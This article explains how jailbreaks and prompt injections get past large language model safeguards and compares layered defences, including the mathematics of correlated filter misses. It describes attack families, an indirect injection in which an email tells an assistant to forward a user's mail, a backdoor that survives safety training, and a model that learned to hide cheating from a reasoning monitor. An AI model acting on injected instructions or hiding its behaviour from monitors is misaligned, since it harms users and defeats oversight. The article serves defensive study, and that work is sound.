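# Combining reactive filters and proactive system-level measures to defend large language models

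## What do these defences protect against, and where can they act?

A large language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes which words are likely to come next. Companies build chatbots, coding tools and office assistants on such models. They want these systems to do what people ask, but not to write malware for a criminal or send a user's private mail to a stranger. People regularly get around these limits, either by wording a request in a way the developers did not foresee or by planting instructions in text that the model will read. Some defences are filters that catch an attack as it arrives. Others are measures taken beforehand that make attacks harder to mount or limit the damage. Surveys of the field mostly recommend combining the two. To judge that advice, a reader needs to know how the attacks work and where in a running system a defender can act against them.

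### How a model learns to refuse, and why refusal fails

A chat model gets its abilities in pretraining, when the developer trains it to predict the next word over an enormous body of text. Nothing at that stage makes it decline a request. The developer then fine-tunes it on examples of instructions followed well and of harmful requests paired with safe responses. Next, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers and training shifts the model towards the kind they prefer. These steps teach the model a tendency to refuse, which is spread through the same weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts) as its other abilities, rather than stored as a separate list of forbidden requests.

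Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two reasons why this tendency fails. The first is "competing objectives". Models are trained to follow instructions and continue text plausibly as well as to be safe, so a prompt can create a situation in which refusing goes against most of what the model has learned. The second is "mismatched generalization". Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand and answer some requests that look nothing like the ones it learned to refuse.

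They then built attacks from each idea and tried them on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. The attacks succeeded on over 96% of the test prompts, including all 32 in a set drawn from the developers' own red-teaming (testing in which people play the attacker). As a control, they reversed the instructions that set up one such conflict. GPT-4 then gave no forbidden answer to any prompt in the set, which supports the proposed mechanism.

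Those models are long obsolete, and the explanation is still a hypothesis. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it a prominent one but describes the reasons for failure as insufficiently understood. Later results fit it fairly well. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, ran 19 attacks against six models. On GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, famous prompts that ask the model to play a character without restrictions were less effective than asking directly for the harmful content, probably because safety training now covers those characters. Attacks that disguise the request as some other kind of task were more effective. With up to 36 tries per goal, the best of them got a harmful answer for 98 of 100 goals from GPT-4o and 60 from Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 8 and 6 for repeating the plain request. *Generalization Limits of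 Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) conjectures that techniques a model resists one at a time can still work in combination, because safety training didn't cover the combination.

Newer models refuse more jailbreak attempts. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in an internal set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve.

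Wei and colleagues did not expect scale alone to close the gap. Competing objectives come from what training optimises, at any model size, and a bigger model may acquire abilities faster than anyone extends safety training to cover them. They argued for "safety-capability parity", meaning that a safeguard should be as sophisticated as the model it protects, because an attacker can exploit any ability the model has and the safeguard lacks. This standard is hard for filters to meet, because operators like to keep them small and cheap.

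### Jailbreaks, injections and the attacker's access

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce output its safety rules forbid. The attacker is the user, and the people at risk are usually third parties.

Prompt injection instead targets the instructions of whoever built the application. Developers put these in a system prompt, text that the application places before the user's input, for instance to say that the model is a financial assistant and should be concise. In a direct injection, the user types instructions that override the developer's. In an indirect injection, a third party puts instructions in a web page, document or email that the model reads while working for the user, who is often the victim. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, attributes indirect injection to the fact that models receive data and instructions through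 one channel, so anyone who can alter the data can try to instruct the model.

Sources differ on how prompt injection relates to jailbreaking. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, from a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, counts jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection and notes that a user can make a direct injection by accident. Luo and Han follow that usage. NIST defines a jailbreak by its aim and a direct injection by its means, so a single message can be both. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra claims better resistance to jailbreaks and to prompt injections as separate findings. A success rate for "prompt injection" in one paper may therefore describe what another paper calls jailbreaks.

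An attacker's access matters as much as their goal. NIST distinguishes control over queries, the outside resources a model reads, training data, and the model itself. Someone who can only send queries faces every safeguard the operator has installed and can lose their account. Someone who has the weights, as anyone can when a model is released for download, can retrain the model until it stops refusing and run it on their own machine, where the provider cannot filter or log its use or ban the user. Fine-tuning services fall in between, because customers can adjust a model that stays on the provider's computers. Open weights also help attackers target closed models, because attack text developed on an open model sometimes works on closed ones.

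In *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, Wang and Luan (2026) group jailbreaks with poisoned training data and harmful fine-tuning as ways of corrupting a model through data. They put model extraction, which means copying a proprietary model using its answers, in a separate category. A filter on incoming requests addresses only some of these threats, because poisoning corrupts the model during training, before there are any requests to filter.

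The survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024; since revised to cover work up to 2026) divides jailbreaks into six families.

| Family | What it exploits | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Human-crafted | The model's readiness to follow instructions, keep to a role and stay consistent through a conversation | Queries and ingenuity |
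| Optimisation-based | Sensitivity to particular wordings, which automated search can find | Often the weights of some model; for certain methods, only queries |
| Model-exploiting | The training process or the model's internal workings | Access to training data, weights or internals |
| Cross-modal and cross-lingual | Thinner safety training for images and for less common languages | Mostly queries |
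| Agent-driven | The persuasive and planning skill of another AI model | Queries and a capable attacking model |
| Reasoning-exploiting | The written reasoning that some models produce before they answer | Queries |

Machine-optimised attacks often look like gibberish, which a simple statistical filter can flag, though some methods now produce fluent prose. Human-crafted attacks read like ordinary writing. Agent-driven attacks worry Peng and colleagues, most obviously because they remove the human labour. They cite an experiment by Hagendorff and colleagues in which reasoning models, left to hold multi-turn conversations with other models, jailbroke them with an overall success rate of 97%. They also observe that the most dangerous attacks increasingly mix families, so a defence tuned to one family may face an attack that combines several.

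### One request through a deployed system

Suppose an employee asks an assistant connected to her mailbox to summarise the morning's messages and reply to a supplier. One of the messages contains a hidden instruction to forward her correspondence to an outside address.

The earliest defence is **training**, which happens months before she types anything. The developer doesn't have her mailbox at this stage, but can use examples to shape how the model treats any mailbox. The model can learn to refuse harmful requests, and to give instructions found in a document less authority than those of the developer or the user. This protection applies wherever the model runs, but it is slow to change once somebody finds a new attack.

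An **input check** scans text before it reaches the model and either lets it through or blocks it. It may search for keywords or use a guard model, a separate model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. It runs before the model answers, so it can't examine the answer. In this case the employee's own words are harmless, so the check helps only if the operator also runs it on the emails the assistant fetches.

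**Prompt rewriting** alters the same text. The application can paraphrase the request, add a reminder of the safety rules, or mark the emails as material to read and not to obey. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the system can add instructions to the system prompt when a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) flags a likely attempt to produce spam or malware. This kind of rewriting still relies on the model to act on the added words.

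During **generation**, a defender can inspect the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes to produce each word. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that check activations for signs of cyber abuse. Other methods change which words the model chooses as it writes the answer. Only whoever runs the model has this access, which a firm renting a model over the internet generally lacks.

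An **output check** examines both the request and the answer. Even if a jailbreak disguised the question, instructions for making a poison are still recognisable in the answer, unless the attacker got the model to disguise that too. The check can withhold the answer or pass it to a second model for revision. It may not help the employee, because the summary on her screen can be fine while the harm lies in a forwarded email.

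That harm has to pass through a **tool call**. The model cannot send mail itself; it writes a command that ordinary software carries out. The software has the name of the tool and the address of the recipient, and it can refuse, ask the employee to approve, or lack permission to send outside the company. None of these controls requires knowing whether the model was fooled. NIST suggests designing applications on the assumption that a model exposed to malicious input will produce malicious output. OpenAI adds a more discerning check at this point for Astra, using classifiers that examine the model's reasoning and actions and stop what looks unauthorised. In ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, the user may then have to review the action, while for outside software that calls the model directly, the task stops.

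**Account monitoring** covers many conversations and mostly works after the fact. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and analyses the summaries for each account, to find misuse that looks harmless in any single interaction. It can then warn the user or close the account. It also recommends that companies building on its models warn, slow down or suspend repeat violators, and invites them to pass on scrambled user IDs so that it can trace violations more precisely. OpenAI has Astra refuse a broader range of cyber requests from accounts it rates as higher risk. Sanctions like these do little against the attack on the mailbox, because the account belongs to the victim.

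Luo and Han divide the path into six stages, ending at the finished answer. That suits a chatbot, but an assistant that can send, buy or delete things also needs defences at the two later points.

### What the numbers measure

Attack success rate is the share of harmful goals for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. If $D$ is the set of goals and $I(Q_d)$ is 1 when a judge scores the attempt on goal $d$ as a success and 0 otherwise, then

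$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\sum_{d} I(Q_d)}{|D|}$$

Suppose testers run a jailbreak for 200 harmful goals and a judge, now usually another language model, finds 60 harmful answers. The attack success rate is 30%. The testers then install an input filter and repeat the test. This time the judge finds 10 harmful answers, so the rate falls to 5%.

Next they send 1,000 harmless requests. The filter blocks 20 of them, so its false positive rate is 2%. The model itself declines another 30. Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests by the model or any safeguard around it, is therefore 50 in 1,000, or 5%, which is the rate users experience. Neither the attack success rate nor the over-refusal rate is very informative alone, since a filter that blocks everything has an attack success rate of zero but also refuses every harmless request.

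Because most traffic is harmless, a filter that wrongly blocks 2% of harmless requests can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones. If one request in a thousand is harmful and the filter catches every one, then out of a million requests it blocks 1,000 harmful ones and 19,980 harmless ones, so about 95% of the blocked requests are harmless. Anthropic, whose classifiers must process trillions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), lists limiting action against benign content as a design constraint. OpenAI warned before Astra's release that its checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work.

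All these rates depend on the testers' choices. Judges can mistake failed attacks for successes and successful attacks for failures. Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic reply as a success without checking its accuracy, so their figures measure how often models failed to refuse, not how often the replies were usable for harm. The attack success rate also depends heavily on how many tries are allowed per goal. Test sets such as XSTest and OR-Bench consist of harmless requests that sound dangerous, and a filter that rarely blocks everyday questions can block far more of these.

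## What do surveys mean by reactive, proactive and system-level defence?

One way to classify a defence is by where it acts on the path of a request, but surveys use several others, and they disagree about which measures are "reactive", "proactive" or "system-level". Adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist attacks by training it on examples of them, counts as proactive in one survey and reactive in another. Readers need to know which measures each term covers to follow the advice to combine reactive and proactive ones.

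### Five categories and a claimed shift

Peng and colleagues, whose survey first appeared in October 2024, sort defences against jailbreaks into five categories.

Prompt-level defences, such as keyword filters, mostly work on the request before it reaches the model. Paraphrasing the request breaks attacks that depend on exact wording, and self-reminders add an instruction to answer responsibly. A perplexity filter catches gibberish by blocking text to which a language model assigns a low probability.

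Model-level defences change the model. Besides adversarial training, the survey lists safety fine-tuning, pruning (deleting some weights) and unlearning, which tries to remove harmful knowledge. It also includes "moving target" defences, which switch between models or vary a model's settings from one query to the next, so that an attacker can't prepare for a fixed target.

Multi-agent defences give several model instances different roles in judging an answer. The one example is a framework named AutoDefense.

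The "proactive system-level" category has two examples. LLM Salting, from the security firm Sophos, lightly fine-tunes each deployed copy of a model to refuse in an internally different way, so that a jailbreak prepared on one copy should not work on another. SafeBehavior assesses the intention behind a request, then the drafted answer, and rewrites the answer when the assessment is uncertain. The "other" category contains everything else, including methods that have a model assess its own answer and methods that make safety disclaimers more probable as the model generates text.

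Peng and colleagues also claim that the field has to change direction, because AI models now devise jailbreaks and attackers manipulate the written reasoning of other models. Defenders used to concentrate on filtering prompts and detecting bad outputs, which the survey calls reactive defence. Peng and colleagues argue that defenders need proactive measures, which change the conditions that allow a jailbreak to work, and their conclusion calls for both kinds. But their case for proactive defence as a whole category is thin, because it rests on two methods that have little in common and did well in tests by their own inventors.

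### How other surveys divide the field

A simpler scheme goes by time. Weng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *MMJ-Bench*, compared attacks and defences for models that read images as well as text. They define proactive defences as measures taken to prevent attacks before they occur, and reactive defences as responses to an attack that is under way or that someone has detected. They catalogue seven defences and count three as proactive: fine-tuning on a safety dataset, unlearning, and adding safety modules for images. The four reactive ones are:

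- a safety prompt placed in front of the input
- a method that alters the input in several ways and checks whether the answers disagree
- a method that compares images with harmful queries to spot manipulated ones
- "steering", which adjusts the model's activations as it works

Two surveys instead classify defences by whether they have to recognise the attack. *Attack and defense techniques in large language models* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) first contrasts detection with protection, which it describes as proactive, but calls protection "prevention" when it discusses individual methods. There, prevention means processing the model's inputs, outputs or internals to weaken an attack, while detection means monitoring inputs and outputs and responding to whatever looks malicious. *LLM Security* (Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal, 2025) also distinguishes detection from prevention, but defines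 prevention by its result, which is that the model should manage its task even when somebody has tampered with the data. It lists ten prevention methods and six detection methods.

Wang and Luan sort jailbreak defences by location, into prompt, model and system levels. The system level includes guard models, multi-stage filters, rules about the tools and memory that an AI agent (a model that can take actions) may use, and monitoring of the running system. They sort defences against some other threats by timing. For example, a developer can defend against harmful fine-tuning by hardening the model beforehand, screening the data during fine-tuning, or repairing the damaged model afterwards.

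*From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (Mao, Cui and colleagues, 2025) divides defences into input-level, output-level and joint. It calls this division "response timing", although the categories also describe where a defence acts. It also divides defences by technique, into rules of thumb, machine learning, detection of adversarial inputs, and hybrids.

The table places seven defences in each scheme. One of them, SmoothLLM, sends the model several randomly altered copies of a request and returns an answer that agrees with the majority. An asterisk marks a placement inferred from a scheme's definitions.

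| Defence | Peng and colleagues | Weng and colleagues | Liao and colleagues; Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal | Wang and Luan | Mao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Prompt-level, reactive | Reactive* | Detection | Prompt* | Input* |
| Self-reminder | Prompt-level, reactive | Reactive* | Prevention | Prompt* | Input* |
| SmoothLLM | Model-level, reactive | Reactive* | Prevention | Prompt* | Joint* |
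| Safety fine-tuning | Model-level, reactive | Proactive | Prevention* | Model | No clear place* |
| LLM Salting | System-level, proactive | Proactive* | Prevention* | Model* | No clear place* |
| AutoDefense | Multi-agent, neither label | Reactive* | Detection | System* | Output* |
| SafeBehavior | System-level, proactive | Reactive* | Both* | System* | Joint* |

### Where the labels conflict

The surveys contradict each other most plainly on training. Weng and colleagues give fine-tuning and adversarial training as examples of proactive defence. Peng and colleagues put both at the model level. In the caption to their overview of defences, they label the prompt and model levels reactive and only the system level proactive. The caption looks wrong in the everyday sense of the words, since this training finishes before any user types anything.

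More charitably, "reactive" could mean that developers design the defence in response to known attacks. This would fit Peng and colleagues' objection that model-level defences need retraining when new attacks emerge, and that adversarial training may not help against strategies it never covered. But the caption also covers pruning and unlearning, which don't depend on examples of attacks. The survey also calls red-teaming proactive, even though the attacks it finds are natural material for adversarial training.

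The surveys also describe proactive defences as changing the conditions for a jailbreak instead of detecting it after the fact. LLM Salting fits that description, but SafeBehavior mostly doesn't, because it screens the request and then checks the answer.

The name "system-level" doesn't fit either method well, since LLM Salting is fine-tuning and SafeBehavior is a sequence of checks on input and output. Peng and colleagues say system-level defences intervene "at the representation or reasoning level of the model itself". Wang and Luan use the term for nearly the opposite, the machinery around the model. The Peng survey also uses the term inconsistently, because its list of priorities for 2026 separates system-level protections from representation-level and reasoning-level ones. Both methods date from 2025, after the survey first appeared, so Peng and colleagues probably added the category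 to an existing scheme.

A developer who copied the two examples would fine-tune the model and check its text, but the assistant that can send mail from an employee's account could still write to any address. A developer working from Wang and Luan's list would look at what the mail tool is allowed to do. The two kinds of measure also suit different people, since a company that rents its model can restrict the tool but generally can't salt the model.

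Schemes that classify defences by input and output also have trouble with tools. In an example from Mao and colleagues, a shopper asks an agent for 20 apples, but an attack makes the agent put 10 bananas in the cart. To cover this case, "output" has to include what the agent does as well as what it writes.

Weng and colleagues classify safety prompts as reactive, while Liao and colleagues classify them as proactive. A safety prompt can be called proactive because the developer writes it in advance. It can also be called reactive because it takes effect when the application handles a request, although the application adds it to every request, harmful or not, and isn't responding to an attack it has noticed.

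Even a single survey may describe SmoothLLM as more than one kind of defence. Liao and colleagues cite it in their introduction for detecting malicious inputs and later list it under prevention. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal also list it under prevention, but explain that unusual patterns in the answers can reveal adversarial inputs. Peng and colleagues cite the SmoothLLM paper for moving target defence, at the model level, and elsewhere describe the method as altering prompts. The inconsistency is understandable because SmoothLLM both scrambles the wording of an attack and tests the answers for signs of a jailbreak.

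Detection also differs from reaction. One of Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal's detection methods searches a training set for poisoned examples, which a developer can do before the model exists. Their preventive methods include fine-tuning to remove a backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behaviour) that an attacker has already planted.

Finally, the categories can scatter methods that do much the same job. All five of Peng and colleagues' categories contain some check on the model's output or behaviour:

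- real-time output monitoring, at the prompt level
- an "alignment checking function", at the model level
- AutoDefense, in the multi-agent category
- the middle stage of SafeBehavior, at the system level
- self-assessment by the model, under "other"

Someone who picked one method from each category could end up with five versions of the same protection.

### When a measure acts, and what it changes

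Most of these conflicts arise because surveys use a single label to describe both when a measure acts and which part of the system it changes. A measure can act before an attack arrives, while the system is handling it, or afterwards. It can change the input text, the model, the answer, or the tools, permissions and accounts around the model.

Whether a defence is reactive or proactive depends on when it acts, not when it was installed, since every defence, including a filter, has to be prepared in advance. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights whether or not anyone attacks, whereas a filter does nothing until a request arrives.

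Whether a defence comes before or after the attack also depends on which attack one means. Safety fine-tuning comes before a jailbreak, while fine-tuning that removes a backdoor comes after the poisoning but may still come before anyone uses the trigger.

| Part changed | Before the attack arrives | While the system handles it | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text going in | — | Perplexity filter, guard model on inputs, paraphrasing, self-reminder | — |
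| Model | Adversarial training, unlearning, LLM Salting | Steering of activations, changes to the choice of words | Repair after harmful fine-tuning |
| Answer | — | AutoDefense, self-assessment, guard model on outputs | — |
| Tools, permissions, accounts | Narrow permissions | User approval of a tool call | Suspension of the account |

Adversarial training and LLM Salting belong in the same group because both change the model before an attack arrives. SafeBehavior acts while the system handles a request and covers both the input and the answer. Steering changes the model during a request, so Wang and Luan can call it model-level and Weng and colleagues can call it reactive without contradiction.

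Against some threats, defences are mostly useful after the attack. Liao and colleagues judge that current defences can't completely prevent an attacker from copying a model by collecting its answers. They turn instead to watermarks, hidden signals that help an owner identify the copy later and go to court.

The old labels are still useful if they are defined more narrowly. A reactive defence detects an attack as it arrives and blocks it. A proactive defence is in place beforehand and makes attacks harder to mount or limits the damage they do. "System-level" refers to the software, permissions and operation around the model. "Multi-agent" means only that several model instances share the work, which might be checking a request, an answer or a planned action. A self-reminder acts during every request without detecting anything, so it is neither clearly reactive nor clearly proactive, and it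 is easier to describe what it does than to choose a label.

For some defences, the questions have to be asked of each part separately. StruQ, which Liao and colleagues list as prevention against prompt injection, has a front end that separates instructions from data and a model fine-tuned to read the separated format. The fine-tuning changes the model in advance, while the front end changes the text at each request.

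The two questions can also show that a combination is less varied than its labels suggest. Peng and colleagues would call a keyword filter reactive and SafeBehavior proactive, but both examine text during the same request. Weng and colleagues would call safety fine-tuning proactive and a safety prompt reactive, but both depend on the model doing as it was trained or told. An output filter and narrow permissions differ in when they act and what they change, so it is more plausible that one would hold when the other fails, though only testing can show whether it does.

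## Why would several imperfect defences do better than one?

A second layer of defence helps only against attacks that it catches and the first one misses, and it also has drawbacks. The advice to combine defences starts from the fact that each one lets some attacks through, which is a weak argument on its own because ten filters that all miss the same attack stop it no better than one does.

### The argument in the surveys

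Peng and colleagues compare their categories and conclude that no single layer provides complete coverage, so developers should build layered systems. Li and Fung (2025), in *Security Concerns for Large Language Models*, reach the same conclusion for a wider range of threats, including AI agents that deceive their operators. They sketch a design with controls on the input, a model trained to resist attacks, checks on the output and continuous oversight. Neither survey lays its reasoning out in steps, but it seems to be this:

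1. Every kind of defence misses some attacks.
2. Different kinds miss different attacks.
3. Each kind has its own costs, so an operator can't just turn one of them up until nothing gets through.
4. Therefore a combination covers more than any one defence does.

The surveys support the first premise well. They describe the familiar gaps in perplexity filters and adversarial training, and Li and Fung also cite an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which a deliberately planted backdoor survived fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training.

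They mostly assume the second. The assumption is reasonable, since a filter that reads prompts cannot inspect the weights, where a backdoor may be hidden. But neither survey reports how often two defences miss the same attack, and Li and Fung report no test of any combination. In their table of limitations, they warn that adversarial training may not generalise beyond the attacks it used and that specialised classifiers may not generalise either, so a new kind of attack could get past both.

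For the third premise, the surveys mostly describe the drawbacks of defences without measuring them. Paraphrasing can garble an innocent request, heavy safety training makes a model refuse too much, and using several cooperating models takes time. Since catching more attacks tends to mean refusing more harmless requests, an operator has a reason to prefer several moderate defences to one extreme one. However, the drawbacks don't offset each other, so someone using a system with a paraphraser, an overcautious model and a slow group of checking models puts up with all three.

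Several imperfect defences can do better than one by covering different attacks or by giving several chances to stop the same attack. Suppose half of all attacks are jailbreaks and half are poisoned training data. An input filter misses 10% of the jailbreaks and all of the poisoning, while a check on the training data misses 10% of the poisoning and all of the jailbreaks. Each misses 55% of attacks alone, and together they miss 10%, but any particular attack still faces only one defence that could stop it. Peng and colleagues seem to have this kind of benefit in mind when they write of "complementary threat vectors". The very small failure rates that people associate with layering come from redundancy, where one attack has to get past several defences that could each have stopped it.

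### Slices of Swiss cheese

The usual picture of redundancy is the "Swiss cheese" model of James Reason, a psychologist who studied accidents. Dung and Mai (2025) summarise it in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. Each protection is a slice of cheese, and its holes are the conditions in which it fails. An accident normally happens only when the holes in all the slices line up. Engineers call stacking such protections defence in depth. Nuclear safety, for example, relies on dependable normal operation, on surveillance, and on emergency plans in case both fail. Dung and Mai note that Google DeepMind and OpenAI both appeal to the same idea when describing their approaches to safety.

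Dung and Mai compare one safety technique that fails with probability 0.01 with ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If the ten fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, it is one in ten, which is ten times the single technique's failure rate. Dung and Mai discuss ways to train and design safe models rather than filters, but the same arithmetic applies to both.

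In an accident, the holes line up by chance, but an attacker looks for the place where they line up and can try again after missing it. The slices also have to lie in the attack's path, so in the mailbox example, a check that reads only the summary shouldn't count as a layer against the forwarded email.

### How often do two layers miss the same attack?

Take two filters that each miss 10% of attacks. They fail independently if knowing that the first missed an attack says nothing about whether the second will miss it too. In that case both miss $0.1 \times 0.1 = 1\%$. More generally, if each misses a share $p$ and the correlation between their misses is $\varphi$, then

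$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \varphi\,p(1-p)$$

At $\varphi = 0$ this gives 1%, and at $\varphi = 1$ it gives 10%, so the second filter adds nothing. At $\varphi = 0.5$ it gives $0.01 + 0.5 \times 0.09 = 5.5\%$, so the second filter stops fewer than half of the attacks that get past the first, whereas an independent filter would stop 90%. Such a correlation is plausible. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found two AI judges that each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions and both missed 5.2%.

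For filters with different miss rates, $p_1 \le p_2$, the formula becomes

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_1p_2 + \varphi\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The filters can't both miss more attacks than the better one misses alone, which puts a ceiling on the correlation:

$$\varphi_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_2)}{p_2(1-p_1)}}$$

If one filter misses 1% of attacks and the other misses 10%, the correlation between their misses can be at most about 0.30. At that seemingly mild correlation, the weaker filter catches nothing that the stronger one misses.

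Filters' errors might be correlated because the filters share something, such as training data or an underlying model. Errors can also be correlated between filters that share nothing, because some attacks are harder to catch than others. Suppose half of attacks are easy and each filter misses 2% of them, while the other half are hard and each filter misses 18%. Each filter then misses 10% overall. If the filters err independently on any given attack, both miss 0.04% of the easy attacks and 3.24% of the hard ones, or 1.64% of all attacks. Nine in ten of the attacks that get past the first filter are hard, so the second filter misses 16.4% of the attacks that reach it.

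### What software engineers found

Software engineers worked on this problem in the 1980s. They hoped to make critical software more reliable through N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and a majority vote among the programs' outputs determines the result. They expected this to work because they assumed that separately written programs fail independently.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that this is unlikely even if the teams never communicate. They let $\theta(x)$ stand for the share of programmers whose program would fail on input $x$, which amounts to the difficulty of that input. For two programs picked at random, each with average failure rate $p$,

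$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = p^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The chance of a joint failure exceeds the independent prediction by the variance in difficulty. In the example of the two filters, each input's difficulty is 8 percentage points above or below the average, so the variance is $0.08^2 = 0.0064$, or 0.64%. Adding that to the independent prediction of 1% gives the 1.64%. Failures are independent only if all inputs, except those that practically never occur, are equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee thought this unlikely in most applications. They also stressed that a low failure rate is not evidence of independence.

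They illustrated the effect with an invented distribution of difficulty that they considered reasonable, in which an average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. A majority vote would need five programs to bring the system's failure rate below one in a billion if the programs failed independently, but seventeen once the variation in difficulty is included.

Eckhardt and Lee showed that adding programs can make a vote less reliable, because on some inputs most programmers make a mistake and the wrong answer wins. This doesn't apply to a stack of defences where any layer can block an attack, since one correct layer is enough. An added layer can't create a new miss unless it interferes with the others. Layers do sometimes interfere, though. A paraphraser placed before a perplexity filter could turn a gibberish attack into smooth prose that the filter accepts. Li and Fung describe a subtler case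 from Baker and colleagues, who had a monitor read a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating. When they also penalised the model in training for the thoughts the monitor flagged, the model could learn to keep cheating while its reasoning looked innocent, which made the monitor less useful.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested independence on real programs. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a small anti-missile program from one specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each version had to pass 200 tests to count as finished. The experimenters then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program they trusted.

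The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, while their individual failure rates would predict only about 126 such inputs if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Some of the shared faults came from the same misunderstanding. For example, four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is false at limited numerical precision. Many joint failures involved programs from both universities, so classmates thinking alike does not explain the pattern.

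Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result might not extend to other applications. They suggested that the shared faults may have arisen because some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, or because ordinary testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. The second possibility would be a problem for AI defences, because developers who tune every layer against the same published attacks could end up with layers that miss the same remaining attacks. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* models a similar trade-off in ordinary software, where debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse.

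Littlewood and Miller, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, generalised Eckhardt and Lee's model to versions that teams develop by different methods. They found that such diversity makes joint failure less likely, because what is hard for one method may not be hard for another. In the example with easy and hard attacks, suppose the second filter has the opposite strengths, missing 18% of the attacks that are easy for the first and 2% of those that are hard for it. Each filter still misses 10% overall, but both miss only $0.02 \times 0.18 = 0.36\%$, compared with 1% if their failures were independent. This is the best argument for combining defences of different kinds, as the surveys advise, instead of adding a second filter much like the first. It depends on different attacks being hard for each defence, and defences from different categories may still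 miss the same attacks.

### What an extra layer costs

Misses and false alarms combine in opposite ways. An attack has to get past every layer, but a harmless request fails if any layer objects to it. If two filters each wrongly block 2% of harmless requests, and do so independently, together they block

$$1 - (1-0.02)^2 = 3.96\%$$

If 1,000 of a million requests are hostile, the two filters together block about 39,600 harmless requests, roughly 19,600 more than one filter would. If each filter misses 10% of attacks, adding the second stops 90 more attacks when the misses are independent and 45 more when $\varphi = 0.5$. The second filter therefore blocks about 220 or 435 more harmless requests, respectively, for each additional attack it stops. That may be acceptable if the attacks could help someone make a weapon, but probably isn't if they would only produce mildly offensive text.

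These figures also assume that false alarms are independent. If both filters flag exactly the same harmless requests, the total false alarm rate stays at 2%. An operator would therefore like filters that miss different attacks but flag the same harmless requests. Such filters are hard to find, because two filters that react to the same alarming words will probably miss many of the same attacks too.

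The operator could instead block a request only when both filters flag it. If the filters' errors are independent, the false positive rate would fall to 0.04%, but an attacker would need to get past only one of them, and the pair would miss 19% of attacks. A combined false positive rate therefore means little unless the reader knows how the verdicts were combined.

Extra layers also routinely add delay, especially when a layer calls another language model. Dung and Mai use the term "safety tax" for whatever an operator gives up to make a system safe, most often performance. The more operators have to give up, the more tempted they are to skip the safety measures. A long stack of checks could end up providing little protection if a product team switches half of it off to make the application faster.

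### When the attacker can keep trying

A miss rate describes one attempt. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Two independent filters that each miss 10% of attacks together let 1% through, so an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the correlation between the filters' misses is 0.5, 5.5% of attacks get through, and the attacker has about the same chance after 18 tries.

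Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can err in either direction. Attackers learn from refusals. Peng and colleagues describe an automated method in which one model keeps revising its request based on another model's replies, often succeeding in fewer than 20 queries. People also share prompts that work, so someone's first attempt may use a prompt that took another person a hundred tries to find. Both effects make the formula overestimate how well the defence works.

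Repeating a failed idea has the opposite effect. A fixed filter gives the same verdict on the same text every time, and probably a similar one on a close variant, so 100 versions of one attack may amount to only a few independent tries. The operator may also close the account well before the hundredth. The 63% is better treated as a warning about how fast small probabilities accumulate than as a forecast.

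### The case for one strong layer

Someone could accept this arithmetic and still prefer to improve a single defence. Two filters with correlated misses that together miss 5.5% of attacks and wrongly block 3.96% of harmless requests do worse on both counts than one filter that misses 5% and wrongly blocks 3%. The single filter is also likely to be faster, and a team with only one filter to maintain can test it more thoroughly. The surveys don't compare the two approaches on the same budget, so they don't show whether a team could build such a filter for the same money.

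Dung and Mai reply that no known technique is dependable enough to rely on alone when failure could be catastrophic. Coding mistakes and device malfunctions also limit how reliable any single technique can become. They argue that research should often favour a technique that shares few failure modes with existing ones, even if it fails more often. The formulas support this. If a system already has a filter that misses 10%, adding one that misses 5%, with a correlation of 0.5, lowers the joint miss rate to about 3.8%, while adding one that misses 20% but fails independently lowers it to 2%. The reply is convincing where the stakes are very high and a different kind of layer is available, but it is a much weaker case for adding a third guard model that resembles the first two.

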